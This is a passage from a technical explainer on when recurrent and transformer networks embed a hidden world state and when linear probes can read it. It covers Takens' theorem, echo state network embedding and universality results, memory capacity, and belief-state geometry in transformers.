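By Takens' theorem, Φ is an embedding for a generic observation function ω. For a world with three dimensions, seven successive readings from one gauge are enough to determine its state. The version that Hart and colleagues use requires that the world states form a compact manifold and that φ and its inverse are twice differentiable. It also restricts periodic states, which recur after a fixed number of steps. Only finitely many may have a period of 2q or less, and at each one with a period k below 2q, the derivative of φ^k must have distinct eigenvalues.

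"Generic" means that the good observation functions form an open and dense set. A good function stays good under any small enough change, and a bad one can be made good by an arbitrarily small change. One bad function is the w coordinate of the Lorenz system, a chaotic model with three variables u, v and w. The system's attractor has two wings, and changing the signs of both u and v swaps them but leaves w and the equations the same. So we can't tell which wing the system is on from readings of w alone, however many we take.

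The number is 2q + 1 because two q-dimensional surfaces typically miss each other once the space has more than 2q dimensions. For example, a closed curve has q = 1. In a plane, it may cross itself like a figure eight, and a small nudge only moves the crossing. In three dimensions, a small nudge lifts one strand off the other.

The conditions on periodic states cover cases where later readings add no new information. A world state that never changes gives the same reading at every step, so its list of readings lies on the line where all entries are equal. A whole surface of such states could not fit on that line without different states sharing the same list.

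### From lists of observations to random reservoirs

Grigoryeva, Hart and Ortega (2021), in *Learning strange attractors with reservoir systems*, obtain Takens' list as a special case of a linear reservoir, with the update x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Cz(k). Here the synchronization has an explicit formula:

f(m) = Cω(m) + ACω(φ⁻¹(m)) + A²Cω(φ⁻²(m)) + …

If C puts the new observation into the first entry, and A moves every entry down one place and drops the last, then the state is the last N observations, which is Takens' list in reverse order.

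Their main theorem replaces this special A and C with random ones, whose entries are all drawn independently from continuous distributions. A is scaled down far enough for the series to converge smoothly. If N is larger than both 2q and the lowest common multiple of the periods of all periodic states, then with probability 1, f is an embedding for a generic observation function.

The first N terms of the series are the last N observations multiplied by a matrix Q with columns C, AC, …, A^{N−1}C. Randomness makes Q almost surely invertible, because its determinant is a polynomial in the random entries, and a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere is zero with probability 0. Multiplying by Q therefore preserves all the information in those observations. The remaining terms, from older observations, could still make two world states coincide. Much of the proof shows that a tiny change to ω prevents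 this.

The theorem allows the world only finitely many periodic orbits of any length, which is a stronger assumption than in Takens' theorem, where only the short ones are restricted. This excludes maps that are chaotic by the definition in *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (Jalan, Feng and colleagues, 2026), because their periodic points are dense. A continuous motion sampled at regular intervals usually avoids the problem, because a closed orbit is periodic for the sampled system only if its period is a rational multiple of the sampling interval, which would be a coincidence.

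Grigoryeva and colleagues also tested small random reservoirs on such motions. One had seven linear units and received only the first coordinate of the Rössler system, another chaotic system with three variables. When they projected the reservoir's states onto the three directions of greatest variance, the resulting shape closely resembled the original attractor.

Some guarantees for linear networks don't require randomness. In *Linear Recurrent Neural Networks as Time-Delay Embeddings*, Ng and Kutz (2026) stack several successive network states into one long vector. This vector is an embedding if the list of observations is already one and the largest singular value of the weight matrix is less than ½(1 + s²), where s is the smallest singular value. This is a weaker kind of result, since a single state may not be enough to give an embedding. Ng and Kutz leave nonlinear networks to future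 work.

### What remains unproved for nonlinear networks

For echo state networks with a nonlinear σ, Hart and colleagues proved only that f is an embedding with some probability α greater than 0. This result, their Weak ESN Embedding Theorem, assumes Takens' conditions, at least 2q + 1 units, and random A and C whose distribution covers every value that the condition on ‖A‖ allows.

Hart and colleagues first construct one network for which f is an embedding, a chain in which each unit passes half its value to the next. The units therefore hold successively older observations, which σ distorts reversibly. They then show that f remains an embedding if the weights change by a small enough amount, so randomly drawn weights have a positive chance of being close enough to the chain's. The theorem gives no lower bound on the probability α, which could be one in a billion. Hart and colleagues conjectured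 that f is almost surely an embedding, as in the linear case. To prove this, they would still need to show that an arbitrarily small change can repair any network that fails.

*Generic and Isometric Embeddings in Reservoir Computers* (Hart, 2025) comes closer. If the world has finitely many periodic orbits, again with distinct eigenvalues, and N is greater than 2q, then f is an embedding for a generic observation function and a generic reservoir map. "Generic" here means generic among all smooth maps that synchronize with the world, not just those of the form σ(Ax + Cz + b). Hart argues that this result explains why random echo state networks nearly always give embeddings in practice, because with enough units they can approximate any relationship.

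Two gaps remain between this theorem and the conjecture. First, echo state networks of a given size have finitely many weights, so they form a thin slice of the space of all smooth maps, and a generic set can miss that slice entirely. For example, the points off a given line form a generic set in the plane, and that set misses the line. Second, a generic set can have low probability. For example, small intervals around every fraction between 0 and 1 can have lengths that add up to 0.01. Together the intervals are open and dense, but a random number between 0 and 1 lands in them at most 1% of the time.

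Ortega and Rossmannek (2025), in *Stochastic dynamics learning with state-space systems*, prove that fading memory holds for generic inputs even in networks without the echo state property. This helps to explain why reservoirs work when nobody has checked that they contract, but it doesn't show that different world states give different activations. The network with C = 0 has fading memory, yet its activations carry no information about the world. The conjecture therefore still seems to be open, and Jalan and colleagues' tutorial of October 2026 gives the result for echo state networks in its weak form, with probability α.

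### Recoverable, but by what function?

Even a proven embedding can be hard to use. In the chain of halving units, the seventh unit receives the oldest observation at no more than 1/64 of its original size. All the information is present, but a little noise would hide it, as with the faint features in kernel regression.

An embedding guarantees only that *some* smooth function recovers the world state from the activations. *Data-driven reconstruction of dynamical systems using Takens' Theorem, manifold learning* (2026) notes that Takens' theorem leaves the form of this function open. To predict the next observation from a reservoir's state x, the readout has to recover the world state, advance it one step and apply the observation function. This composition, ω(φ(f⁻¹(x))), is generally nonlinear. Grigoryeva and colleagues say that their linear reservoirs need nonlinear readouts, although linear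 ones are standard in the field. To predict the Lorenz system from noisy observations with 20 linear units, they used a neural network with ten hidden layers as the readout.

A linear probe can fail completely on a perfect embedding. Suppose we want to read sin 2θ from the dial. It is positive in two opposite quarters and negative in the other two, much like the stairwell lamp. Any linear probe on x1 and x2 computes a weighted sum of cos θ, sin θ and a constant. If all angles are equally likely, sin 2θ is uncorrelated with each of these, so the best linear probe has an R² of 0. A quadratic probe computes sin 2θ exactly, as 5·x1·x2 − 4·x1².

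Hart also proves that some reservoirs have an embedding that preserves all lengths and angles of the world's state space, but this doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can read every function of the state. Storing the hand's position as (cos θ, sin θ) preserves every distance along the circle, yet the best linear probe for sin 2θ scores 0. Adding more linear units wouldn't raise the score, since each would hold another weighted sum of cos θ and sin θ. For a linear probe to read sin 2θ, the reservoir itself has to combine past observations nonlinearly.

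## When is a linear readout of that state enough?

A linear readout needs nonlinear units to recover a target like sin 2θ from the dial, but they are not always enough. Some nonlinear reservoirs encode the hand's full position, yet a linear readout still can't recover a whole class of targets from them, however many units they have.

### A point on a circle

The hand now turns by one radian at each step instead of a quarter turn. One radian is not a rational fraction of a full turn, so over a long run the hand visits all parts of the circle equally often. The network receives only cos θ, and the target is cos 2θ. This target doesn't require memory, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1 is a function of the current input.

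Start with a linear reservoir of any size. Its state is a weighted sum of past observations:

f(θ) = C cos θ + AC cos(θ − 1) + A²C cos(θ − 2) + …

Every delayed cosine is a mix of the same two functions, since cos(θ − j) = cos j · cos θ + sin j · sin θ. Collecting terms gives

f(θ) = p cos θ + q sin θ,

where p is the sum of the vectors cos(j)·AʲC and q is the sum of the vectors sin(j)·AʲC. If p and q are not parallel, a linear probe can read both cos θ and sin θ exactly. They are parallel only if C is an eigenvector of A, which has probability zero for random weights and two or more units. But the best linear probe for cos 2θ has an R² of 0, for the same reason as with sin 2θ.

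Now give the units a tanh, but no bias, so that the update is x(k+1) = tanh(Ax(k) + C cos θ(k)). Compare two hands that are always half a turn apart. Their observations have opposite signs at every step. If the two network states also have opposite signs at one step, then everything inside the tanh flips, and because tanh(−s) = −tanh(s), the next states have opposite signs too. Herteux and Räth (2020), in *Breaking Symmetries of the Reservoir Equations in Echo State Networks*, give this proof by induction for any input sequence. With the echo state property the starting state doesn't matter, and so

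f(θ + π) = −f(θ).

A probe with constant c that outputs c + s at θ therefore outputs c − s at θ + π. The target has the same value y at both angles, so the two squared errors add up to 2(c − y)² + 2s², and any nonzero s makes the fit worse. The best probe is a constant, and R² is 0 at any width. The same is true of sin 2θ and every other target that repeats after half a turn.

A bias inside the tanh removes this obstacle. Two units without any memory are enough to show it:

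h1 = tanh(1 + cos θ), h2 = tanh(1 − cos θ).

Half a turn swaps h1 and h2, so their sum stays the same. The probe 4.39 − 3.57(h1 + h2) predicts cos 2θ with an R² of 0.998. The tanh curve has no curvature at zero, but the bias moves the units to a part of the curve that bends, which supplies the square of cos θ. A constant offset in the input can have the same effect because the input weights turn it into a bias, but a constant in the readout can't, since the failing probe above already had one.

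Herteux and Räth measured how much this matters in practice. They trained reservoirs of 200 tanh units to predict the next state of the Lorenz system, then let them run on their own predictions. On the original data, whose third variable averages about 23.5, the reservoir without a bias made good predictions for about 7 Lyapunov times (a small error typically grows by a factor of e in one Lyapunov time). After they shifted the data to a mean of zero, a routine step in machine learning, this fell to 1.6. Adding a constant to the readout raised it only to 2.6, but either putting random biases inside the tanh or adding the square of every activation to the readout raised it to 11.0. Biases are now customary in echo state networks, according to *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data* (2026).

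### A theorem for ridge-trained readouts

With biases and enough units, a linear readout can approximate any reasonable function of the world state. Hart, Hook and Dawes (2020), in *Echo State Networks trained by Tikhonov least squares are L^2(μ) approximators*, prove a version of this for readouts fitted by ridge regression, which is also called Tikhonov least squares. Their theorem has five assumptions:

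1. The world's rule φ is continuous and reversible, and it is ergodic, which means that a typical long run visits every region of the state space in proportion to that region's share of the long-run distribution. The training data come from such a run.
2. The observation is a continuous function of the world state, and the target has a finite mean square.
3. The synchronization map from world states to network states is one-to-one, with a continuous inverse.
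4. Only the first N of the network's T units feed back into it, and their weight matrix has a norm below 1.
5. The remaining T − N units have random weights and biases whose distributions cover all real values.

Then for any ε > 0, the readout's mean squared error over the long-run distribution is below ε if the network is wide enough, the training run is long enough and the ridge penalty is small enough.

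The fourth assumption looks odd but explains why the theorem works. The first N units hold the world state in some one-to-one form, which an embedding theorem might guarantee. The other units compute random nonlinear functions of those N activations and the current input, so they are a layer of random features on top of the embedding. The proof divides the error into three parts of at most ε/3 each:

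1. The target is a function of the N activations and the current input. With enough random units, some weighted sum W* of them approximates that function.
2. The penalty term λ‖W*‖² is small once λ is.
3. Ergodicity makes averages over the training run converge to averages over the long-run distribution, so the weights fitted to a long run are close to the ideal ones.

The dial meets the first assumption when it turns by one radian per step. It wouldn't if it made quarter turns, because the hand would visit only four angles, and a readout fitted to those could be badly wrong at all other angles.

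Hart and colleagues describe the third assumption as highly non-trivial. They also consider it a notable weakness that the theorem is non-constructive, since it gives no value for the width, the run length or the penalty. No formula for the run length could cover every ergodic world, because some converge arbitrarily slowly. The guarantee also covers only average error. This may be enough for a probe, but small errors can accumulate when a forecast uses each prediction as the next input.

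### Reading a hidden variable of the Lorenz system

In the same paper, Hart and colleagues tested a linear readout on the Lorenz system. The network received only the first variable, u, and the target was the third, w. The problem is the same as with the circle, because the symmetry between the attractor's two wings reverses the sign of u but leaves w unchanged. A linear reservoir, or a tanh reservoir without a bias, would therefore have an R² of 0 on data that cover both wings equally.

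Their network had 300 tanh units, with input weights and biases drawn uniformly between −0.05 and 0.05. All units fed back into the network, and the norm of A was exactly 1, so the experiment didn't meet the theorem's fourth and fifth assumptions. They fitted the readout with a ridge penalty of 10⁻⁹ on between 300 and 4,000 time steps, and measured the error over 20,000 steps. The linear readout approximated w well, and more training data improved it. The error dropped suddenly, rather than smoothly, when the training run crossed to a different wing, presumably because the new wing supplied information that the old one lacked. The result fits Hart and colleagues' belief that the theorem's special structure is unnecessary.

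They show the errors only as curves. *Reservoir observer enhanced with residual calibration and attention mechanism* (Liu, Xiao and Chu, 2026) gives figures for a similar network with 400 tanh units, a bias and a linear readout. The mean squared error for w, averaged over 100 random networks, was 0.030. That is an R² of about 0.97 if the paper scaled w to a variance of 1, and higher if it kept the original units, in which the variance is about 70.

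When the input was w, which can't reveal the sign of u or v, Liu and colleagues used u² and v² as targets. The errors were tiny, at about 0.000001 and 0.0001. The first of these is less surprising than it looks. Two of the Lorenz equations are u̇ = 10(v − u) and ẇ = uv − (8/3)w. Together they imply

u² = 20w − 17.3w̄,

where w̄ is a weighted average of recent values of w, with weights that fade by a factor of e every twentieth of a time unit. So u² is a nonlinear function of the world state but a linear function of the input history, and even a linear reservoir could approximate it.

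The same network did badly on another chaotic system, the Rössler system, when it received only the third variable. Its mean squared error for the second variable was 76, far worse than always predicting the mean. The error fell to 2.5 when Liu and colleagues added a second reservoir that processed the first one's errors, along with features measuring how similar the current state was to 50 past states. The input history therefore contained much of the missing information, but the original readout couldn't extract it.

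### Universality theorems

Other theorems make no assumption about a world behind the inputs. *Echo state networks are universal* (Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2018) concerns filters with fading memory. A filter here is a rule that turns an input sequence into an output sequence, stays the same over time, and uses only present and past inputs for each output. For any such filter, any bound on the inputs and any ε > 0, the paper proves that some echo state network with a linear readout stays within ε of the filter's output at every time step and for every input sequence within the bound. This is a stronger guarantee than a small average error.

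Their theorem left open whether the approximating network has the echo state property. Gonon and Ortega (2020), in *Fading memory echo state networks are universal*, show that one can always choose a network that does, for any activation function that is bounded, not constant and has a limited slope. Their proof builds the network in three steps, each of which adds an error of at most ε/3:

1. Because the filter's memory fades, a function of the last K + 1 inputs is close enough to it.
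2. An ordinary network with one hidden layer approximates that function.
3. A chain of K groups of units supplies the old inputs. Each group approximately copies what the previous group held one step earlier.

Signals only move forward along this chain, so the starting state has no effect after K + 1 steps. The chain therefore has the echo state property.

These weights depend on the target, so each filter has a suitable network, but a researcher with a probe already has a network and wants to know what can be read out linearly from it. The theorem of Hart and colleagues is closer to this situation because they draw the random weights independently of the target. Both universality theorems also allow a bias inside the activation function. Without a bias, a tanh network can't approximate the rule "output the square of the current input", for the same reason that it can't produce cos 2θ.

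### Very wide reservoirs as kernels

As with a random hidden layer, we can work out which targets a wide random reservoir makes easy to read by finding its kernel. At each step, a reservoir applies random weights and a nonlinear function to its previous state and the new input, which is what a random feature map does. Dong, Ohana and colleagues (2020), in *Reservoir Computing meets Recurrent Kernels and Structured Transforms*, used this equivalence to study what happens as the number of units N grows.

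Suppose two copies of the same reservoir start at zero and receive different input sequences, z and z′. Let K_t be the inner product of their states after t steps, with each state scaled by 1/√N. For a wide reservoir, K_t approaches a fixed value that follows the rule

K_{t+1} = k(σ_r²K_t + σ_i² z(t)·z′(t)).

Here k is the kernel of a single random layer, assumed to depend only on the inner product of its two inputs, and σ_r² and σ_i² set the sizes of the recurrent and input weights. The result is a kernel between whole input histories, so a ridge probe on a very wide reservoir makes nearly the same predictions as kernel regression with this recurrent kernel. The earlier results about norms and eigenvalues then apply to functions of the input history.

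Dong and colleagues prove that the error of a single step shrinks like 1/√N. Errors from earlier steps carry over, multiplied at each step by Λ, which is σ_r² times the steepest slope of k. If Λ is below 1, the total error stays below 1/(1 − Λ) times the single-step error, however long the sequence is. For Λ = 0.5, that limit is twice the single-step error. The proof assumes a bounded activation function and new random weights at every step. Real reservoirs keep the same weights, so they also tested fixed weights on 50 random input series. The inner products still converged to the kernel with bounded activation functions, but with ReLU units they diverged over time when the recurrent weights were large.

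The sign obstacle remains even at infinite width. With tanh units and no bias, flipping the sign of one of the two input histories flips the sign of K_t, so no part of cos 2θ lies in the kernel's space.

### How much one state can hold

A network of fixed width can't make every function of its input linearly decodable at once. To measure how it divides its capacity, researchers feed it a stream of independent random numbers s(t) and fit linear readouts to many functions of that stream. Memory capacity is the sum of the R² values for s(t), s(t − 1), s(t − 2) and so on. Information processing capacity extends the sum to nonlinear functions, such as the product s(t − 1)s(t − 3). It uses a complete set of mutually uncorrelated functions, usually products of polynomials.

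The total can't exceed the number of linearly independent activations, by the same counting argument that limits random features:

1. Recombine the L independent activations into L uncorrelated features with variance 1. This doesn't change what a linear probe can read.
2. The R² for any function in the set is now the sum of its squared correlations with the L features.
3. For each feature, the squared correlations with all functions in the set add up to 1 if the input history determines the feature, and to less than 1 if noise contributes to it.

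The sum over the features is at most L, and it equals L in a noise-free network that has the echo state property. A network that computes more nonlinear functions of its inputs must therefore hold fewer of those inputs in linear form. For example, 100 independent units can hold 100 past inputs linearly, but only 12 if they must also hold every square and pairwise product of those inputs. Twelve inputs require 12 + 78 = 90 dimensions, and thirteen would require 104.

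The bound depends on the number of linearly independent activations, which can be smaller than the number of units. A linear reservoir of 100 units that receives cos θ from the dial has only two linearly independent activations, because its state is always p cos θ + q sin θ for fixed vectors p and q. Its R² values for cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ and all higher frequencies add up to 2.

Even activations that are independent in this sense can be correlated, and Takasu and Aoyagi (2025), in *Neuronal correlations shape the scaling behavior of memory capacity*, show that these correlations affect how the capacity is used. They simulated random networks of 1,000 tanh units and fitted readouts to only L of them. Memory capacity rose with L, but more and more slowly. All units receive the same input, which makes their activations weakly correlated, so each extra unit adds less new information about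 past inputs. Without these correlations, their calculations predicted that memory capacity would grow in proportion to L. Including the correlations reproduced the slowdown up to a certain L, beyond which their approximation broke down.

In a noise-free network with the echo state property, total capacity still has to equal L, so whatever doesn't go to memory must go to nonlinear functions. Takasu and Aoyagi found that as L grew, these functions appeared in order of degree, starting with the lower-degree polynomials. Capacity for even degrees was exactly zero because their network had no bias. They suspect that correlations also explain this order, but they could not derive it. If this pattern holds more widely, a probe that reads more of a random network's units mainly gains complicated functions of recent inputs and little extra memory.

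A common design separates the two jobs. A nonlinear function g first transforms each input, and a linear reservoir then supplies the memory:

x(t) = Ax(t − 1) + Bg(s(t)).

*A hidden bottleneck in classical and quantum linear reservoir computing* (Nokkala, Centrone and Arzani, 2026) proves that, for functions of the input at any single delay, such as s(t − 3)², the reservoir's capacity is no higher than the capacity that g(s) alone has for the same functions of the current input. The reservoir's state is a sum of terms AʲBg(s(t − j)), each of which depends on the input at only one delay. Because the inputs are independent, only the term with the same delay as the target can help to predict it. That term is a linear function of g(s) at that delay, so a linear readout of it can do no better than a linear readout of g(s) itself.

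Nokkala and colleagues call this bottleneck hidden because the total capacity can still be large when many delays each add a little. The same formula implies that if the inputs average zero, a linear reservoir can't compute a product such as s(t − 1)s(t − 2) at all, whatever g is, because no sum of functions of single inputs is correlated with that product. Matsumura and Haga's task of comparing the current bit with the one ten steps earlier depends on a product of this kind, so the recurrent part of the network has to be nonlinear to solve it.

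The argument relies on independent inputs, but inputs from a predictable world aren't independent. For example, the animal population follows s(t) = 4s(t − 1)(1 − s(t − 1)). If g leaves the input unchanged, a linear readout of a linear reservoir that holds the last two inputs can recover the square of the earlier one exactly, since s(t − 1)² = s(t − 1) − s(t)/4. No unit in the network has to square anything, because the next input already depends on the square.

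## What becomes linear when the world state is uncertain?

In the examples so far, past observations determined the world state. Often, though, several states remain possible no matter how many observations arrive. The most a network can then represent is a belief state, which is the probability distribution over hidden world states given everything observed so far. The probability of any future observation is a linear function of the belief state.

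### Two coins

A dealer has two coins, a fair one and a biased one that lands heads 90% of the time. After each toss, the dealer switches coins with probability 10%. An observer sees only whether each toss lands heads or tails. This is a hidden Markov model, a process whose hidden state changes at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current value, and produces an observation at each step.

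Let a be the observer's probability that the next toss uses the biased coin, and b = 1 − a the probability that it uses the fair one. Then

P(heads) = 0.9a + 0.5b,
P(heads, heads) = 0.774a + 0.270b.

The 0.774 is the chance of two heads starting from the biased coin, 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5). Every future sequence has its own pair of fixed weights, because once we know the coin, earlier tosses don't help predict later ones.

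The belief changes with each toss. After heads, the two probabilities become proportional to

0.81a + 0.05b and 0.09a + 0.45b.

The 0.05, for example, is the chance that the fair coin lands heads and the dealer then swaps. From an even belief, these sums are 0.43 and 0.27. They add up to 0.70, the probability of heads, and dividing by it gives the new belief, (0.614, 0.386). In matrix form, with the belief as a row vector η and one matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ for each observation x, the update is

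η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. Only the division is nonlinear. An observer can even multiply the matrices for a whole sequence and divide once at the end.

Log-probabilities are not linear in the belief. The log-probability of tails is −2.30 if the coin is certainly biased and −0.69 if it is certainly fair. If the two coins are equally likely, a linear function would give −1.50, but the true value is log 0.3 = −1.20. Logarithms would simplify the update if the dealer never swapped coins. Each head would then add 0.59 to the log-odds, log(a/b), and each tail would subtract 1.61, with no division.

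The average of any function of the hidden state is also linear in the belief, because it is the sum of the function's values weighted by their probabilities. If a probe is fitted to the true coin (1 for biased, 0 for fair), the best prediction under squared error is the probability *a* that the coin is biased. A linear probe can therefore do as well as any predictor if the activations encode *a* linearly. Its R² will still be below 1, because the tosses don't fully reveal which coin it is.

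A linear decoder could also recover sin 2θ from a belief over positions on the dial, but not from the pair (cos θ, sin θ). With 360 possible angles, though, representing that belief takes 359 dimensions instead of two.

### Kernel mean embeddings

If the hidden state is continuous, a complete list of probabilities would be infinitely long. The kernel mean embedding of a distribution P replaces the list with an average feature vector:

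μ_P = E[φ(X)], where X is drawn from P.

Any function in the kernel's space has the form f(x) = w·φ(x). Since w is fixed, it can move outside the average:

E[f(X)] = E[w·φ(X)] = w·μ_P.

So the single vector μ_P gives the expectation of every function in the space as an inner product. If φ has one entry per state, equal to 1 for that state and 0 for the others, then μ_P is the belief state. If φ(x) = (1, x, x²), then μ_P gives the expectation of any quadratic, but two distributions with the same mean and variance have the same embedding. The Gaussian kernel is *characteristic*, which means it always gives different distributions different embeddings.

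Embeddings mix in the same way as distributions. If the observer assigns 30% probability to one state and 70% to another, the embedding of the next observation is 0.3 times the embedding for the first state plus 0.7 times the embedding for the second.

### Filtering by linear algebra

Updating a belief as observations arrive is called filtering. The formula above needs the hidden states and their transition probabilities, which are usually unknown. A predictive state representation avoids this by using predictions of future observations as the state. For the coins, the probability p of heads on the next toss is enough, since p = 0.5 + 0.4a. Substituting this into the formula for two heads gives P(heads, heads) = 1.26p − 0.36, so the new value of p is

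(1.26p − 0.36)/p after heads, and (0.5 − 0.46p)/(1 − p) after tails.

If p is 0.7, it becomes 0.746 after heads and 0.593 after tails. These rules contain no reference to coins, so a statistician could estimate their constants from a long record of tosses. *A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Hidden Markov Models* (2008) gives a method for doing this for processes with finitely many possible observations.

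In 2010, Le Song and colleagues used kernels to extend the idea to continuous observations, in a method called Hilbert space embeddings of hidden Markov models. *Two-Manifold Problems with Applications to Nonlinear System Identification* (2012) explains how it finds a state:

1. Kernels turn stretches of past and future observations into feature vectors.
2. The method computes the covariance between past and future features. Noise that the past can't predict is uncorrelated with the past, so it drops out. A principal component analysis of the future features alone would keep it.
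3. A singular value decomposition finds the few directions that account for most of this covariance, and the coordinates along them serve as the state.

Filtering then means multiplying the state by an operator that depends on the new observation, and rescaling the result. *Hilbert Space Embeddings of Predictive State Representations* (2013) extends this to systems that also receive actions. Its conditioning step can use *Kernel Bayes' rule* (2010), which computes the embedding of an updated distribution by inverting a covariance matrix with a ridge penalty.

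These methods assume that the statistics of the process stay the same over the training record and that a few dimensions capture everything predictable. They also need stretches of observations long enough to distinguish the states. The kernel versions need the relevant conditional averages to lie in or near the kernel's function space. Unlike a transformer trained by gradient descent, these methods use coordinates that their designers chose so that prediction would be linear.

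### Belief states in a small transformer

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a transformer learns such coordinates anyway. They trained four-layer transformers with a 64-dimensional residual stream to predict the next token of a hidden Markov model from contexts of up to ten tokens.

The first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. At each step it stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's favoured token with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075. A belief about the three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token's update maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself. Repeated updates produce copies within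 copies, so the possible beliefs form a fractal.

Shai and colleagues computed the correct belief for every input and fitted an ordinary least-squares probe from the 64 activations of the final layer to the three probabilities. The probe's outputs closely reproduced the fractal. They also ran three checks:

- The probe's error fell gradually over the course of training.
- A probe fitted to a random 20% of the inputs had a similar error on the other 80%.
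- When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the probe placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

Their second process, RRXOR, repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third that is 0 if the first two agree and 1 if they differ. It has five hidden states and 36 possible belief states. Suppose an observer knows where each group of three begins. Whether the first bit is 0 or 1, the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the next-token prediction is the same. But the beliefs differ, because if the second bit is 1, the third will be 1 when the first bit was 0, and 0 when it was 1.

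No single layer of the RRXOR network gave a good linear readout of the belief, but a probe on all the layers together recovered it. Shai and colleagues suggest that the network can merge beliefs with the same next-token prediction before its output, so the final layer need not represent the differences between them. This result is weaker than the one for Mess3 because the combined probe uses at least 256 activations, there are only 2,046 binary strings of up to ten bits, and the cross-validation and shuffling checks were done on Mess3.

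### Would any good predictor do this?

Some early readers found the result unsurprising. A predictor's output depends on the past only through its internal state, so two histories that require different predictions, now or later, must lead to different internal states. Any good predictor therefore has to track the probabilities of the hidden states, as far as they matter for prediction. On this view, Bayes' rule produces the fractal, and any system that tracks those probabilities would show it.

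The paper responds that a belief contains more information than the next-token probabilities, which are all that training directly rewards. A network has to keep distinctions that don't affect the next token but may affect a later one. A belief also differs from a model of the process itself, because it describes what an observer can infer about the current state.

Linear probes on Mess3 can't show whether a network represents the belief or only the next-token probabilities, because each is a linear function of the other. Mess3's transition matrices imply that the probability of token A is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of the state that favours A, and the same holds for the other two tokens. RRXOR separates the two. In RRXOR, distances between the beliefs read from the network matched distances between the true beliefs well, but distances between the 36 next-token predictions explained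 only 31% of the variation in distances between the beliefs read from the network.

The readers' argument is strongest for recurrent networks, where only the activation carries information about earlier inputs. A transformer can attend to earlier positions again, so it doesn't need to store a fully computed belief at every position. Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers "much less obvious".

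In either case, the argument shows only that the information must be present. A network could store log(a/b) or a³ instead of a and predict just as well. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as any function of the history that is sufficient for predicting the future, and all three versions meet that definition. Good prediction alone therefore doesn't explain why the information is linearly decodable.

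### How attention approximates the update

Bayesian filtering takes one observation at a time, but a transformer processes all positions in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a one-layer transformer does instead on versions of Mess3. After the attention module, the activation at position d is approximately a linear image of

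π + Σ_{s≤d} (1 − 3x)^{d−s} v(z_s).

Here π is the belief before any tokens, x is the probability of moving to each of the other states, and v(z) is a fixed shift for token z. With x = 0.15, a token's influence is multiplied by 0.55 at each step. Each token adds its own shift regardless of the other tokens, which produces a different fractal from the true one. The MLP then transforms this fractal into nearly the correct shape.

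The formula also predicts that one attention head is not enough when x is above 1/3. The factor 1 − 3x is then negative, so the corrections must alternate in sign, but attention weights can't be negative. Networks with one head represented the belief incompletely in this case, and a second head fixed the problem.

### Other networks and processes

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, found the same geometry in transformers and three recurrent architectures, while the same probe fitted poorly on randomly initialised networks. Two of the processes they trained on have no hidden Markov model with finitely many states, but each can be tracked with a three-dimensional vector. The same kind of formula updates this vector, and every future probability is a linear function of it, but its entries aren't probabilities of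 hidden states. Trained networks encoded this vector linearly. A probe may therefore be finding a compact code for the future rather than a belief about particular hidden states, especially since many different hidden Markov models can generate the same data.

The training goal matters too. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to generate such sequences from random noise instead of predicting them. These networks had no observations to infer a state from, and they developed noise-driven orbits.

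When the world has several parts, a joint belief about all of them needs many dimensions. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes into a single stream of tokens. A joint belief about all five varies in 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only 10. During training, the number of dimensions that held 95% of the activations' variance fell to about 10, and each process had its own subspace. Early in training, networks tended to represent the processes separately even when they weren't quite independent and separating them made predictions worse.

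*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) reports separate beliefs even for two processes that react to each other, with an R² of at least 0.992. Replacing one belief with another moved the predictions about 98% of the way to the correct new values, though this didn't work for every process tested.

A linear probe on separate beliefs can't exactly read some probabilities that depend on both. For example, if two independent coins land heads with probabilities p and q, both land heads with probability pq, which isn't a linear function of p and q.

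### Large models and ordinary text

Large language models seem to form belief states for processes that appear only in their prompts. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on sequences of 20,000 tokens generated by 40 hidden Markov models. Once the language models' predictions had settled, linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process. Probes for shuffled or random beliefs did very badly.

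However, a high R² can partly reflect simpler information. Balcells and colleagues also ran the models on sequences in which each token depended at most on the one before, and tested how well probes could read beliefs computed from the last few tokens. The scores were surprisingly high for most families of processes. Scores were still higher on sequences from the full process in most cases, which is stronger evidence than a high R² alone that the models track more than recent tokens.

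Replacing the encoded belief with another moved the models' predictions towards those for the new belief, mostly when the edit was in the last third of the layers. Since a belief determines the next-token probabilities, this result doesn't show whether the rest of the belief affects predictions beyond the next token.

The result is much weaker in natural-looking text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026), a language model wrote documents while being steered along one of eight directions arranged in a ring. The hidden state was the active direction, which occasionally changed to a neighbouring one. A 110-million-parameter transformer trained on these documents encoded the correct belief with an R² of only 0.49. A control network, trained on text in which the state jumped to any of the other seven directions, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the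 score therefore came from recognising the eight styles of text, and at most a small part came from knowing how the state moves. There was no gap between the networks before the first change of state, when knowing how the state moves can't help.

### Why probabilities?

It remains unclear why networks should encode beliefs linearly in probabilities rather than in some other coordinates. The output layer gives a reason to expect log-probabilities instead. For each token, it computes a weighted sum of the final normalised activation, then applies a softmax across these sums. The next-token log-probabilities must therefore be linear in that activation, up to a constant shared by all tokens.

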